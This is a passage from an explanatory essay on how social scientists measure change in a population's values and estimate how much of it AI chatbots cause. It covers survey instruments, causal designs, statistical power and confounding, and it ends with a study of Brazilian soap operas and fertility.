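# Measuring change in a society's values and tracing it to AI

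## What value change is, and what it takes to name its cause

Value change is a lasting shift in what the members of a society treat as important in life. Sociologists and psychologists have tracked it for decades, mostly by asking large samples of people the same questions every few years, as the World Values Survey teams do in many countries. AI chatbots have been a new possible cause since the public release of ChatGPT in 2022, and people now consult them about their jobs, health and private troubles.

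To support a claim that AI is changing a society's values, researchers have to show that the values changed and estimate how much of the change AI caused. The second step is called attribution. A pollster can document a change without knowing its cause. An experimenter who shows that a chatbot changes its users' answers may still know very little about the country those users live in.

### Values, attitudes and priorities

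A value is a broad goal, such as security or achievement, that guides a person's choices across many situations. An attitude is an evaluation of one particular thing, such as a policy or a candidate. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose questionnaires are among the most established in the field, makes the same distinction. He writes that values transcend specific actions and situations, while attitudes usually refer to specific ones (Schwartz, 2022). A voter can therefore change her attitude toward a tax without changing her values.

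*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) gives an everyday example. Someone is offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner would rather stay where they live now. The person's opinion of the new city is an attitude. The decision also involves two values, personal advancement and commitment to someone close, which will conflict again in decisions about working hours or the care of a parent. Most people hold both values, so the choice depends on how much weight the person gives each relative to the other. A person's value priorities are the relative weights they report giving to different values at a given moment.

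Values also serve as standards. People decide what is good or bad by the likely consequences for what they cherish, and according to Schwartz they are rarely conscious of doing it. The question about AI matters because AI could change the standards by which people judge it. Suppose that ten years of chatbot advice had led a population to put advancement a little further ahead of family ties. If a pollster then asked people whether the chatbots had done them good, they would judge by their new priorities and rate the advice more highly than they would have at the start. Their approval could be sincere and still be weak evidence, since the advice had helped to set the standard they were using. A dated record of people's priorities from before the change would at least preserve the old standard for comparison, though measurement can't settle whether the change is an improvement.

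To keep such a record, researchers need a fixed list of values. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) derives his list from three requirements that every human group faces: biological needs, coordination between people, and the welfare and survival of the group. He arranges the values in a circle, placing those whose goals a person can pursue in the same action next to each other and those whose goals obstruct each other on opposite sides. The original theory divides the circle into ten values, which form four larger groups.

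| Larger group | Values | What people who rank them high seek |
|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | Control over people and resources; success by social standards |
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Independent thought and action; novelty; pleasure |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | The welfare of people close to them, and of all people and nature |
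| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Safety and stability; restraint; respect for custom and religion |

Self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence, and openness to change is opposite conservation. Hedonism sits on the border between openness and self-enhancement. The circle is a continuum, so where to divide it is a matter of convenience, and a later version of the theory divides it into nineteen narrower values. Researchers can also divide it into a personal half (self-enhancement and openness) and a social half (self-transcendence and conservation). The conflict in the job offer is mostly between these two halves.

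The circle can also be used to check the data. For example, Schwartz reports that a person's religiosity usually goes most strongly with tradition, and that the link weakens steadily in both directions around the circle to hedonism. A real change in values should produce a similarly smooth pattern. If achievement rose sharply in a survey while power, next to it, did not change and benevolence, on the far side, did not fall, several motives might be acting at once, or something might have gone wrong with one question.

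Schwartz's main instrument is the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Respondents read short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks it is important to have a good time (hedonism) or never to annoy anyone (conformity). For each description, they choose one of six answers, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The score for a value is the average of its items. GESIS, a German institute for social science data, advises researchers to reverse the raw numbers before averaging, so that a high score means high importance. The European Social Survey, a large cross-national survey, has included the PVQ since the survey began, in a version that had 21 items until recently. Rahman and colleagues used the revised version, the PVQ-RR, which has 57.

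Some people rate everything as important, so to measure priorities, researchers usually subtract a person's average rating from each of that person's scores. Suppose Anna rates achievement 5 and benevolence 6, with an average of 5.5 across all items, while Ben rates achievement 4 and benevolence 2, with an average of 3. Anna's raw rating for achievement is higher, but her adjusted score is −0.5 and Ben's is +1. The adjusted score should predict who takes the job, because it shows how much achievement matters to each of them relative to their other values. Each person's adjusted scores add up to zero, so a value can gain weight only if another loses it, and this measure cannot show a society coming to care more about everything.

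Two things about the PVQ complicate the search for an effect of AI. The first is that its short version is noisy. Its average reliability across the ten values, on an index from 0 to 1 of how consistently the items for one value go together, is 0.57, against 0.77 for the PVQ-RR. The second is that the European Social Survey, one of the best European records of values, switched to a rewritten 20-item scale in its twelfth round, in 2025–26, while chatbots were spreading. The new scale suits people who fill in the form without an interviewer. Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) describe the changes in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*. The portrait for conformity, for example, used to describe someone who believes that people should do what they're told and follow rules even when no one is watching, and now describes someone for whom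 it is important never to violate rules or regulations. Sommer and colleagues say that old and new scores are not directly comparable. They expect the relative importance of the values to stay largely stable, but add that nobody can verify this until the data are in.

Priorities also vary with the moment. A person's broader ranking of values changes slowly, over years, as Rahman and colleagues note in their review of earlier work, while the values active in a particular judgment respond to the context. Schwartz similarly distinguishes priorities in a given situation, such as work, from the general ones around which they vary. When interviewers in Germany tried out the new scale in 2024, several Ukrainian refugees said they had changed since the war began and asked whether to describe themselves as they were before it or as they were now. The designers added the word "now" to the instructions,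 which removes the ambiguity but probably also tilts the answers a little towards the present mood.

### How a whole population can move

Population-level value change is a lasting shift in the average, spread or mix of values in a society. For example, the average rating of security might rise from 4.2 to 4.4.

An average can hide changes in how much people disagree. If half of a town rates tradition at 2 and the other half at 6, and everyone drifts to 4 over twenty years, the average stays at 4 even though the disagreement has disappeared. Much of the worry about AI and culture concerns this kind of narrowing. Rahman and colleagues cite work in which stories written with ideas from AI resembled one another more than stories written without them. In their own experiment, though, people's priorities moved in a common direction without detectably converging, so an average can shift without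 a loss of variety. People's values can also grow further apart, for instance if conservative and liberal users settle on assistants with different leanings.

Averages also move when nobody changes their mind, because older generations die and younger ones take their place. Suppose the old rate tradition at 4.6 and the young at 3.8, and each person keeps the same view for life. The average is 4.2 when the two generations are equal in number, and falls to 4.04 once the old make up 30% of the population. To tell this replacement apart from a change of mind, researchers need to know at least when their respondents were born. A panel, which surveys the same people each time, is better still than a repeated cross-section, which puts the same questions to a fresh sample. If chatbots mainly shape people who grow up with them, surveys of adults will show very little change for years, then a large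 change as those people reach adulthood.

### The society that nobody observes

The causal question compares two societies. One is the society that exists, with AI in it. The other is the same society over the same years without AI, which researchers call the counterfactual. For any measure of values Y,

effect of AI = Y(with AI) − Y(without AI).

AI's effect on a society's values is the difference between its values now and what they would have been without AI. Only the first can be observed. The obvious before-and-after comparison uses the society of 2021 in place of the second, so the result includes the effects of everything else that has happened since, such as a war in Europe and several years of generational replacement. If the achievement score rose by 0.20 points but would have risen by 0.15 anyway, AI's effect is 0.05. The comparison can also hide an effect. If the score stayed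 flat but would have fallen by 0.05 without AI, AI's effect is again 0.05.

A comparison with a world without AI includes AI's effects on employment as well as the effects of using assistants. A person who fears losing their job may come to value security more without ever using an assistant. For some purposes, the better counterfactual is a society with the same amount of AI but with assistants that favor different values.

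In practice, researchers look for a comparison population, a group with less exposure to AI or exposure to a different AI, to stand in for the society they cannot observe. Such groups are getting harder to find. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Pew's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* puts chatbot use at 49%, up from 33% in 2024, although a change in the question's wording may account for some of the rise. One in ten adults turned to chatbots for emotional support. Worldwide, OpenAI counts 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published at the end of September 2026.

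The half of American adults who still do not use chatbots are a poor comparison group for those who do, because the two groups differed before chatbots existed. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* puts daily use at 31% among people aged 18 to 29 and at 7% among those aged 65 and over, and young and old people would disagree about tradition even without chatbots. Statisticians can adjust for age, but it is much harder to adjust for whatever lies behind a lack of interest, which six in ten non-users gave Gottfried and colleagues as a major reason for not using chatbots. A taste for novelty is close to being a value itself (Schwartz's stimulation), so people's existing values may influence whether they use chatbots.

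People who don't use chatbots are also exposed to AI. In a survey by Gottfried and colleagues, six in ten adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Only about half of adults use chatbots, so at least roughly one in ten reads those summaries without using a chatbot. AI can also affect people who don't use it through those who do, and these effects are called spillovers. In the job offer example, the partner may never have used a chatbot but will still hear its arguments over dinner.

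Spillovers can mislead in either direction, as a little arithmetic shows. Let p be the share of users, u the average effect on users and s the average effect on everyone else. The effect on the society is

p × u + (1 − p) × s,

while a comparison of users with non-users recovers, at best, u − s. Suppose that half the population uses chatbots, and that users and non-users alike have moved by 0.10 because users passed on all that they absorbed. The society has moved by 0.10 and the comparison yields zero. Now suppose that non-users recoil and move by 0.10 in the opposite direction. The comparison yields 0.20, twice the effect on users, and the national average has not moved at all. (The spread has.)

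### Designs that stand in for the missing society

The cleanest way to deal with differences between users and non-users is a randomised experiment, in which the researcher assigns people to conditions at random so that age, temperament and curiosity about technology are spread about evenly across the groups. Rahman and colleagues did this with 200 US adults. Some discussed a stranger's dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the others read a fixed AI-generated text. Afterwards, the people who had talked with a chatbot leaned further towards a personal focus than the readers, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the rating scale. By the next task, the gap had shrunk to near zero.

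Because participants were assigned by lottery, the conversation is a credible cause of that gap. But the readers saw AI text too, so the experiment compares conversation with reading and has no group without AI. It also did not measure what participants later said to their families.

Nobody can randomly assign whole societies to different conditions, but events sometimes come close. In a natural experiment, events outside the researcher's control expose some people to a condition and not others, almost at random. Suppose two similar islands both have chatbots until a licensing dispute takes the chatbots offline on one island for a year. The case is useful because the islanders did not choose whether to lose access. But if the dispute began because people on that island already distrusted technology, the loss of access was not close to random.

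With surveys from before and after the quarrel, researchers can go a step further. Difference-in-differences is the change in the exposed group minus the change in the comparison group over the same period. Say that the average rating for achievement rises from 4.0 to 4.3 on the island that kept its chatbots, and from 4.1 to 4.3 on the island that lost them:

(4.3 − 4.0) − (4.3 − 4.1) = 0.1.

Looking only at the first island would have given an effect of 0.3, and comparing the islands only at the end would have given none. The subtraction removes lasting differences between the islands and any change common to both. This works only if the two would have moved in parallel had both kept their chatbots. Researchers cannot test that directly, but they can check whether the islands moved in parallel in earlier years.

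Administrative rules offer another way to isolate AI's effect. Suppose a government gives a free AI tutor to every pupil born on or after 1 March 2015. Pupils born in late February and early March are almost the same age, and their parents did not plan the birth around the rule. In a regression discontinuity design, researchers plot the outcome against date of birth, fit a line on each side of the cut-off, and estimate the effect from the jump between the lines. They learn about pupils born near the cut-off but little about anyone else. The estimate is also misleading if another rule uses the same date, for example if 1 March decides who starts school a year later. And since classmates talk, some of the tutor's influence will reach the February children, which makes the jump smaller than the tutor's full effect.

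All these designs measure effects in the units of a particular questionnaire. To compare results across questionnaires, researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation (SD), the typical distance of individual answers from the average. The 0.31 to 0.43 scale points that Rahman and colleagues found come to 0.37 to 0.51 SD, which implies that individual answers in the comparison group typically lay about 0.84 points from its average. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.5 SD moves a person from the middle of the comparison group to above about 69% of its members, while a shift of 0.05 SD moves them to above about 52%.

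Random error in the questionnaire makes effects look smaller in these units because it spreads the answers out and enlarges the SD. If the short PVQ's reliability is 0.57, a true shift of 0.20 SD appears as about 0.15 (0.20 multiplied by the square root of 0.57).

Detecting small shifts also takes very large samples. A researcher needs about 63 people in each of two randomised groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 SD at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Detecting a difference of 0.05 SD takes about 6,300 per group. A difference-in-differences design with fresh samples before and after compares four averages instead of two, each with its own sampling error, so the requirement doubles to around 12,500 people in each sample. A shift of 0.05 SD across a whole country would still be worth knowing about, particularly if it recurred year after year.

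## What long-running surveys can detect

A survey can show that values have changed since 2022 only if it measured them before then. A few surveys have measured values or related attitudes for decades.

| Survey | Since | How often | Who answers | How they answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 1981 | Every five years or more | A fresh sample in each country, usually at least 1,000 adults | Mostly to an interviewer at home |
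| European Social Survey | 2002 | Every two years | A fresh random sample of people aged 15 and over, equivalent to at least 1,500 people in most countries | To an interviewer until recently; now moving to web and paper forms |
| US General Social Survey | 1972 | About every two years | A fresh sample of adults, 3,309 in 2024 | To an interviewer until 2018; mostly online in 2021; a mixture since 2022 |
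| Understanding Society (UK) | 2009 | Every year | Members of the same households, about 40,000 households at the start | To an interviewer at first; now mostly online |

The World Values Survey (WVS) has the widest reach. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, reports that it has collected the views of more than 450,000 people in 120 countries. A team in each country raises its own money and gives a common questionnaire to its own sample, which should match the population's mix of ages, sexes and regions but may not. World Values Survey Indonesia, for example, lists 1,370 women and 928 men among its respondents in the latest wave. Analysts can correct for this by giving each man's answers more weight. If they didn't, and the next sample had equal numbers of men and women, any value on which the sexes differ would seem to change.

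The European Social Survey (ESS) is run more often and includes Schwartz's questionnaire, so it is probably the better record of value priorities. The US General Social Survey (GSS), run by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, is the oldest of the four. Every round repeats a core set of questions on subjects such as gender roles and confidence in institutions, and most of these questions measure attitudes.

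Understanding Society is a household panel, so researchers can see who changed as well as how far the average moved. But panels like it mostly cover income, work and health, and the people who drop out may differ from those who stay.

### Values in one survey, AI use in another

The latest WVS wave, the eighth, began in January 2024 in Canada and Thailand. It is due to run until the end of 2026, and the World Values Survey (2025) hopes to cover more than 80 countries. Two countries in the same wave can therefore be surveyed two years apart. In the United States, chatbot use rose from about a third of adults to about half between 2024 and 2026, so comparing the wave's early countries with its late ones also means comparing different amounts of exposure to AI. The date of each country's fieldwork is a better guide to that exposure than the wave number. GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*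 provides those dates for the previous round.

It is unclear whether the common questionnaire for the eighth wave includes a question on AI use. The organisers initially planned to repeat about 150 questions, or 60% of the questionnaire, and invited proposals for the rest by 1 December 2022, one day after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The World Values Survey Association's *New Topics for Inclusion into the World Values Survey-8 (2023-2026) Questionnaire* lists subjects they particularly wanted covered, such as misinformation, social media and the polarisation of values, but not AI. A 2025 list of the wave's themes includes science and technology but does not mention AI either. National teams can add up to 40 questions of their own, so some countries may have data on AI use even if most do not.

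In the United States, the 2024 GSS covered AI. NORC's *America's Social Mirror* dates the fieldwork to April through December of that year. The survey included a module on digital societies from the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), a network of research teams that put the same questions to people in many countries. Respondents said how worried they were that AI would take over many jobs within ten years, and how comfortable they would feel if a robot operated on them. They also reported how often they went online to search for information, shop or play games. But ISSP's *Final Source Questionnaire 2024 Digital Societies I* (2023) has no question about whether the respondent uses AI. ISSP finished the questionnaire in August 2023, less than a year after chatbots became a mass product.

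Other surveys have started to ask about AI. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho (2026) write that no standardised global data on how people think about AI exist yet, and that Gallup is now measuring awareness, use and attitudes in more than 140 countries. The Northern Ireland Life and Times survey asked people in 2025 how they use AI (ARK, *Module: Artificial Intelligence*). These data were collected too late to describe society before chatbots, but they can serve as a baseline for measuring later change.

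Ideally, the same people would answer questions about both their values and their AI use. If separate surveys record the two, researchers can only link the results by group. They might find that values changed most in the age groups or regions with the most chatbot users, without knowing whether the users were the people whose values changed.

### How fast values have changed

In *The Silent Revolution* (1977), Inglehart proposed an explanation for why a society's values change slowly. He argued that people give priority to whatever is scarce, and that their basic priorities form before adulthood. People who grew up during a war or a depression would go on valuing order and economic stability even after they became well off. People who grew up in security would care more about free speech and having a say in decisions, priorities he called postmaterialist. The society's values would then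 change as the older generations died.

The first WVS wave fitted this account. Younger people's values differed from older people's, particularly in countries whose economies had grown quickly. But one survey can't show whether the young will stay different. Inglehart later followed birth cohorts, groups of people born in the same years, in six Western European countries from 1970 to 2006. The younger cohorts did not become more materialist as they aged, although all the cohorts became temporarily more materialist when inflation was high.

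Generational replacement changes a society's average values slowly. If adult life lasts about 60 years, newcomers replace roughly 1.7% of adults each year. Even if they differ from the people they replace by a full SD, a very large gap, the national average moves by only 0.017 SD a year, or 0.08 SD in five years. A faster change means that living adults have begun to answer differently, or that the survey or the make-up of the population has changed. In its call for the conference *Cologne 2024*, the European Values Study, a sister project of the WVS, invited researchers to look for this faster kind of change.

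Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey studied how often adults change permanently in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020). They analysed 183 questions from GSS panels, in which interviewers questioned the same people three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. The third interview helps distinguish lasting change from temporary variation. A woman might rate the importance of obedience at 4 in the first interview and at 2 in the second. If she has changed her mind, her second answer predicts her third better than her first does, and she will probably stay near 2. If she has a settled view of about 3 and her answers vary around it, the first two answers predict the third equally well, and the best forecast is 3.

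The results varied between questions, but overall they fitted settled dispositions better. Most changes in people's answers were short-lived or due to measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and on questions about public behaviour and high-profile issues.

If values follow the same pattern, chatbots will barely change most adults' priorities, and any effect will appear first among the young. But Kiley and Vaisey's data end eight years before ChatGPT, so they don't show how adults change when they consult the same assistant every day for years. Each panel also lasted only four years, so a slow drift would have been hard to distinguish from noise.

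In *Worldwide Divergence of Values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev compared countries using World Values Survey answers from about 406,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They found that values grew further apart worldwide, most sharply on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries moved away from the rest. Many social scientists had expected national cultures to grow more alike as countries became richer and better connected. Over the same period, neighbouring countries converged, and geographic proximity became a better predictor of similar values.

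These data end in the year ChatGPT was released, which makes them a useful record of the world before it. Because countries were already diverging, a homogenising effect of AI might at first only slow the divergence, and a researcher who expected countries to become more alike would miss it. The divergence could also complicate difference-in-differences comparisons between these countries, since their trends differed before chatbots existed.

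### Age, period and cohort

Inglehart's thesis is about cohorts, but the same survey figures can come about in other ways. An age effect is a change that comes with growing older. A period effect reaches everyone at the same time, whatever their age, and a cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born in different years. Simple arithmetic links the three:

cohort = period − age.

Someone who turns 30 in 2026 was born in 1996. Any two of age, year and birth year determine the third, so researchers can't vary one while holding the other two constant.

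For example, suppose that in any single survey, the average rating for tradition is 0.01 points higher for each extra year of age, and that the rating at any given age falls by 0.01 points each year. One explanation is that each new cohort is 0.01 points less traditional than the one before, and nobody changes during their life. Another is that people become 0.01 points more traditional with each year they age, while events lower everyone's rating by 0.01 points a year. Both explanations predict the same answers. Even a panel could not distinguish them, because in both cases each person's rating stays flat.

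The general version takes one line of algebra. Let a, p and c be the yearly effects of age, period and cohort. Replacing cohort with period − age gives

a × age + p × period + c × cohort = (a − c) × age + (p + c) × period.

Researchers can use the survey to estimate a − c and p + c, but not a, p or c separately. Adding any number to both a and c and subtracting it from p leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so a larger sample would not help to separate them.

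The explanation matters for forecasting. If the decline in tradition comes from cohorts, it will continue for as long as less traditional people replace more traditional ones. If it comes from events, it will stop when the events do, and people will then grow more traditional as they age. To choose between the two, researchers need an assumption from outside the survey, such as that ageing never makes people less traditional. In this example, that would rule out events making people more traditional, and would limit the cohort effect to a fall of at most 0.01 a year.

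The problem concerns steady trends, and a sudden bend is easier to interpret. If the yearly fall in tradition at every age rose from 0.01 to 0.03 after 2022, researchers could date the bend without knowing what had caused the earlier trend, but they would need enough surveys before and after it. The ESS and the GSS run every two years and might provide them, but a country that takes part in the WVS every five years or so will have only one or two surveys after 2022 for some time.

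AI makes generational change harder to identify because young people adopted it first. Daily chatbot use is more than four times as common among Americans under 30 as among those over 65, so if chatbots affect their users' values, values would shift much more among the young than the old. In a 2026 survey, this would look like a new generation with different values. The gap might last, as Inglehart's thesis predicts. But it could also close, either because the young return to earlier values as they age or because older people take up chatbots and change too, which would leave the whole society changed.

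People who were 25 in 2021 offer a partial check. They were already adults before chatbots arrived, so if values differed only by cohort, they should give much the same answers at 30. If their answers have changed, the cause may be a first child or a mortgage, so researchers can subtract the change seen in earlier cohorts between the ages of 25 and 30. Any remaining change is specific to the years since 2021, and AI is one of several possible causes.

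### Whether the questions still measure the same thing

All of this assumes that respondents understand the questions as they did before. Measurement invariance is the condition that a question measures the same thing in the same way across groups and years. In the standard model, a person's answer depends on the value behind it:

answer = τ + λ × value + error.

Here λ is how strongly the answer responds to the value, and τ is the answer that somebody with a value score of zero would give on average. If λ is the same in two years, then

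change in average answer = λ × change in average value + change in τ.

A shift in τ looks the same as a change in values. For instance, WVS interviewers ask which qualities children should learn at home, with independence as one option. A parent in 2019 may have pictured a child walking to school alone, while a parent in 2026 may picture one doing homework without a chatbot. More parents could then choose independence even if none of them valued it more than before.

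Researchers test for invariance by checking whether answers to a set of questions correlate in the same way in every group. In *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey* (2016), José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested the indices that Inglehart and his colleague Christian Welzel use to compare countries, including one for "emancipative values", which combines twelve questions on personal autonomy, gender equality, freedom of choice and having a voice. The answers did not correlate in the same way across most countries, and only a small group of mostly rich democracies came close. If Alemán and Woods are right, Sweden's and Jordan's scores partly measure different things.

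In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016), Welzel and Inglehart replied that this was the wrong test. They see the index as a sum of separate parts, like a decathlon score, which adds up ten events whether or not good sprinters also tend to be good throwers. They judge the index by whether a country's average score predicts what it should in theory, such as the quality of the country's democracy, and they showed that it does.

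Their argument is a reasonable defence of broad comparisons between countries, although rich countries tend to score high on many things at once, so a correlation with democracy is not decisive. It is a much weaker defence of measuring a small change inside one country. If an index averages twelve questions scored on the same scale, a rise of 0.6 points on one question raises the index by 0.05 points. To attribute such a rise to AI, researchers would have to know which question's score had changed and whether people had come to understand that question differently. Alemán and Woods's demand is the right one for this purpose, and researchers should apply it to comparisons between years as well as between countries.

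The way people take the survey can also shift τ. The GSS relied on face-to-face interviews until the pandemic forced it online in 2021, and since 2022 respondents have answered in person, online or by phone. NORC's *What's New in 2024* warns that apparent changes since 2021 may reflect real changes in opinion, the new methods or both. The GSS also randomly assigned people to be offered either the web form or a face-to-face interview first. Comparing the two groups can show how much the first offer alone affects the results.

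A preprint, *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey*, suggests that web answers differ substantially from interview and phone answers. It compares answers to 143 attitude questions in 2022 and 2024 with those from 2016 to 2018. Interview and phone answers were closer than web answers to the earlier figures on 70% of the questions, and the pattern remained after an adjustment for demographic differences between the two groups. Closeness to the earlier figures doesn't prove accuracy, because opinions may have changed. People willing to answer online may also differ in ways the adjustment missed, and many people answer differently when nobody is listening.

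Unfortunately, several surveys changed their methods in the few years around ChatGPT's release. Some WVS teams also planned to use self-completion in the eighth wave. Online forms create a further risk that respondents will have a chatbot write their answers.

### How small a shift a survey can detect

Even with perfect questions, sampling error hides small changes. Take two simple random samples of 1,500 people, one from before chatbots and one from after. The standard error of an average, meaning the typical distance between a sample's average and the true one, is 1 SD divided by the square root of the sample size. For 1,500 people this is about 0.026 SD. For the difference between two such averages it is √(2/1,500), or about 0.037 SD. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift at the 5% significance level, the true shift must be about 2.8 times that standard error (1.96 for the significance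 threshold plus 0.84 for the 80% chance):

smallest detectable shift = 2.8 × √(2/n) = 2.8 × √(2/1,500) ≈ 0.10 SD.

On a yes-or-no question that divides the country evenly, a change of 0.10 SD is a move from 50% to 55%. Five years of generational replacement would produce a smaller change, 0.08 SD, if newcomers differed from the people they replaced by a full SD. An ordinary pair of national samples would therefore have only about a 60% chance of detecting even this unusually fast change.

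AI's effect could well be smaller. A field experiment with chatbots that ran for several weeks gives a figure of 0.034 SD, which corresponds to a move from 50% to 51.7%. Solving the same formula for the sample size gives

n = 2 × (2.8/0.034)² ≈ 13,600 people in each wave.

This is about four times the main sample of the 2024 GSS.

Real surveys often need more. To save on travel, organisers commonly choose a set of neighbourhoods and send interviewers to several homes in each. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so the eleventh interview on a street adds less information than the first. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect:

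design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of interviews in each neighbourhood and ρ is the correlation between neighbours' answers. With 11 interviews per neighbourhood and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.5. The 1,500 interviews are then worth 1,000 independent ones. The smallest detectable shift rises from 0.10 to about 0.125 SD, and detecting 0.034 SD takes about 20,400 people per wave.

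Weighting also reduces precision. The 2024 GSS added 677 people from minority groups, but NORC cautions that the design effect offsets part of the gain. Some organisers set targets for effective sample size, the number of independent interviews that would give the same precision. The 2017 European Values Study set a target of 1,200, or 1,000 in countries with fewer than two million people. According to documentation of the joint EVS/WVS data, 8 of 16 countries planned for an effective sample size below their target.

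A panel needs fewer people, because each respondent serves as their own comparison. If the correlation between a person's answers in the two waves is 0.6, the required number falls by 60%, from 13,600 to about 5,400. A large household panel could reach that number, but it would have to ask about values in the same way each time.

A change may also become easier to detect over time. If AI moved a society's values by 0.034 SD a year in the same direction, the total would reach about 0.10 SD after three years, and two simple random samples of 1,500 people each would have an 80% chance of detecting it. But the longer researchers wait, the more other events will have affected the same figures.

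### What a trend says about its cause

Suppose a well-run survey with 30,000 respondents in each wave found that Europeans valued security 0.10 SD more than they did in 2021. Sampling error would not be a problem. But over the same period Russia invaded Ukraine, the pandemic ended and prices rose faster than they had for decades. The cohorts Inglehart studied moved towards materialist priorities when inflation was high. Inflation peaked in many countries in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, so his theory predicts that people would value security more around that time even if AI had no effect.

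Australian data on life satisfaction, which is not a value but is easy to track, show how easily a change can be attributed to the wrong cause. ANU's *Most Australians believe life was better 50 years ago* (2026) reports that average life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell from 6.78 in January 2023 to 6.22 in March 2026, the lowest in the series. Chatbots spread over the same three years, but so did many other things, and almost any of them would show the same correlation with falling life satisfaction.

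The British WVS record has a similar weakness. Its last round took place in 2022, as the country was emerging from the Covid-19 pandemic, and the Policy Institute at King's has funding for the next one in 2026. The two rounds fall on either side of the spread of chatbots, but differences between them could also reflect recovery from the pandemic. Older rounds could show whether the 2022 answers were unusual, but not how answers would have changed after 2022 without AI.

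Adding countries reduces sampling error but doesn't remove this problem. Surveying 1,500 people in each of 80 countries would produce 120,000 interviews. However, a rise in food prices or a war can affect dozens of countries at once, and answers from people who lived through the same events can't show what would have happened without those events.

Surveys can still provide evidence for or against AI as a cause. The case that AI caused a trend would be stronger if the trend shifted soon after chatbots spread, shifted earlier in countries that adopted them earlier, and moved towards the values popular assistants tend to promote. It would be weaker if the same trend had already begun in 2015, or if it was equally strong among people with almost no direct or indirect exposure to AI. A precise survey that found no change would also be informative, although another cause could have cancelled out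 AI's effect.

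## How earlier media were shown to change values

A trend in a national survey has no comparison population. Researchers who study television and the internet have often found one, because hills, cable companies or censors determined who could watch or read what. Most of them measured things related to values, such as births, votes, or beliefs about whether hard work leads to success, rather than values themselves. Their studies are still the best guide to how much a new medium can change a population, and to what a researcher must rule out before attributing a change to it.

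### Soap operas and births in Brazil

Between 1960 and 2000, Brazil's fertility rate fell from 6.3 children per woman to 2.3. The government had no population policy, and for a time the law prohibited advertising contraceptives. Television spread over roughly the same period, from 8% of households in 1970 to 81% in 1991. Most Brazilians, in every social class, watched the evening soap operas (novelas) of a single network, Rede Globo.

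In *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2008), La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea asked whether the novelas had contributed to the fall in fertility. They coded the plots of 115 novelas from 1965 to 1999 and found that 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one. The writers kept families small for practical reasons, not to promote family planning. A typical plot revolves around four or five families, and large ones would have made the cast unmanageable.

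The researchers used the order in which Globo reached different parts of the country, because two national trends moving together are weak evidence that one caused the other. The network gave them the year, location and range of every transmitter, and they used these to work out when each of 3,659 small areas first came within range. Four areas had the signal in 1970, about 1,300 in 1980, and 3,147 in 1991. They then matched the date each area first got the signal with census records of how many children women had.

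Globo did not arrive at random. It reached the most developed areas first, and women there already had fewer children. Governments did hand out many broadcasting licences as political favours, which had no obvious connection with local birth rates, but the argument needs more support than that. The researchers therefore estimated a regression of this form:

births in an area in a given year = β × Globo + area effect + year effect + controls + error.

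Globo is 1 if the area was within range that year and 0 otherwise. The area effect absorbs every lasting difference between places, and the year effect absorbs the decline common to the whole country. The controls cover changes in factors such as wealth, schooling, marriage and the number of doctors and nurses. β measures how much further births fell in an area once Globo arrived than elsewhere over the same years. This is the same difference-in-differences as in the example of the two islands, but with thousands of areas and many different arrival dates.

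When the researchers adjusted only for the year, women in areas with Globo had on average about 0.3 fewer children than women in areas without it. Adding the area effects reduced the gap to about 0.03, so roughly nine-tenths of the original difference came from the kind of place that Globo reached first.

The researchers also worked out individual women's birth histories from a 5% sample of the 1991 census. The census did not record when each woman had given birth, so they inferred the years from the ages of the children living with her. A woman living with a two-year-old and a seven-year-old, for example, was counted as having given birth in 1989 and 1984. According to the published results, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), the Globo signal was associated with a fall of 0.5 percentage points in a woman's chance of giving birth in a given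 year. That is 5% of the average chance, and about as large as the fall associated with 1.6 extra years of schooling. By these estimates, the signal accounts for about 7% of the overall decline in fertility.

That estimate attributes a specific, limited share of the change to the medium, which is the kind of answer one would want for AI. It required an enormous amount of data because the effect was so small. A difference of 0.5 percentage points on a chance of about 10% is only 0.017 standard deviations. By the formula for two simple random samples, a survey would need about 56,000 women in each group to detect it reliably.

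### Were the areas already on different paths?

Like any difference-in-differences, the regression assumes that births in the different areas would have followed parallel trends without Globo. If births were already falling faster in the areas Globo was about to enter, the estimated effect of the novelas would include a decline that would have happened anyway.

To check whether births were already in relative decline before Globo arrived, La Ferrara and colleagues replaced the single Globo variable with a separate one for each year from ten years before the signal arrived to ten years after. Suppose Globo reached an area in the third of five years. If the gap in births between that area and the rest of the country ran 0, −1, −2, −3, −4, the decline began before Globo and continued at the same rate. A gap of 0, 0, −2, −2, −2 would instead show a drop that coincided with Globo's arrival. The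 Brazilian data looked like the second series. Births showed no relative decline before Globo arrived, dropped straight afterwards and stayed at about the lower level.

The researchers also ran placebo tests, which apply the same method where there should be no effect. Globo's future arrival in an area did not predict current births there, and neither did its presence in neighbouring areas. In a reverse test, a fall in births did not predict Globo's arrival.

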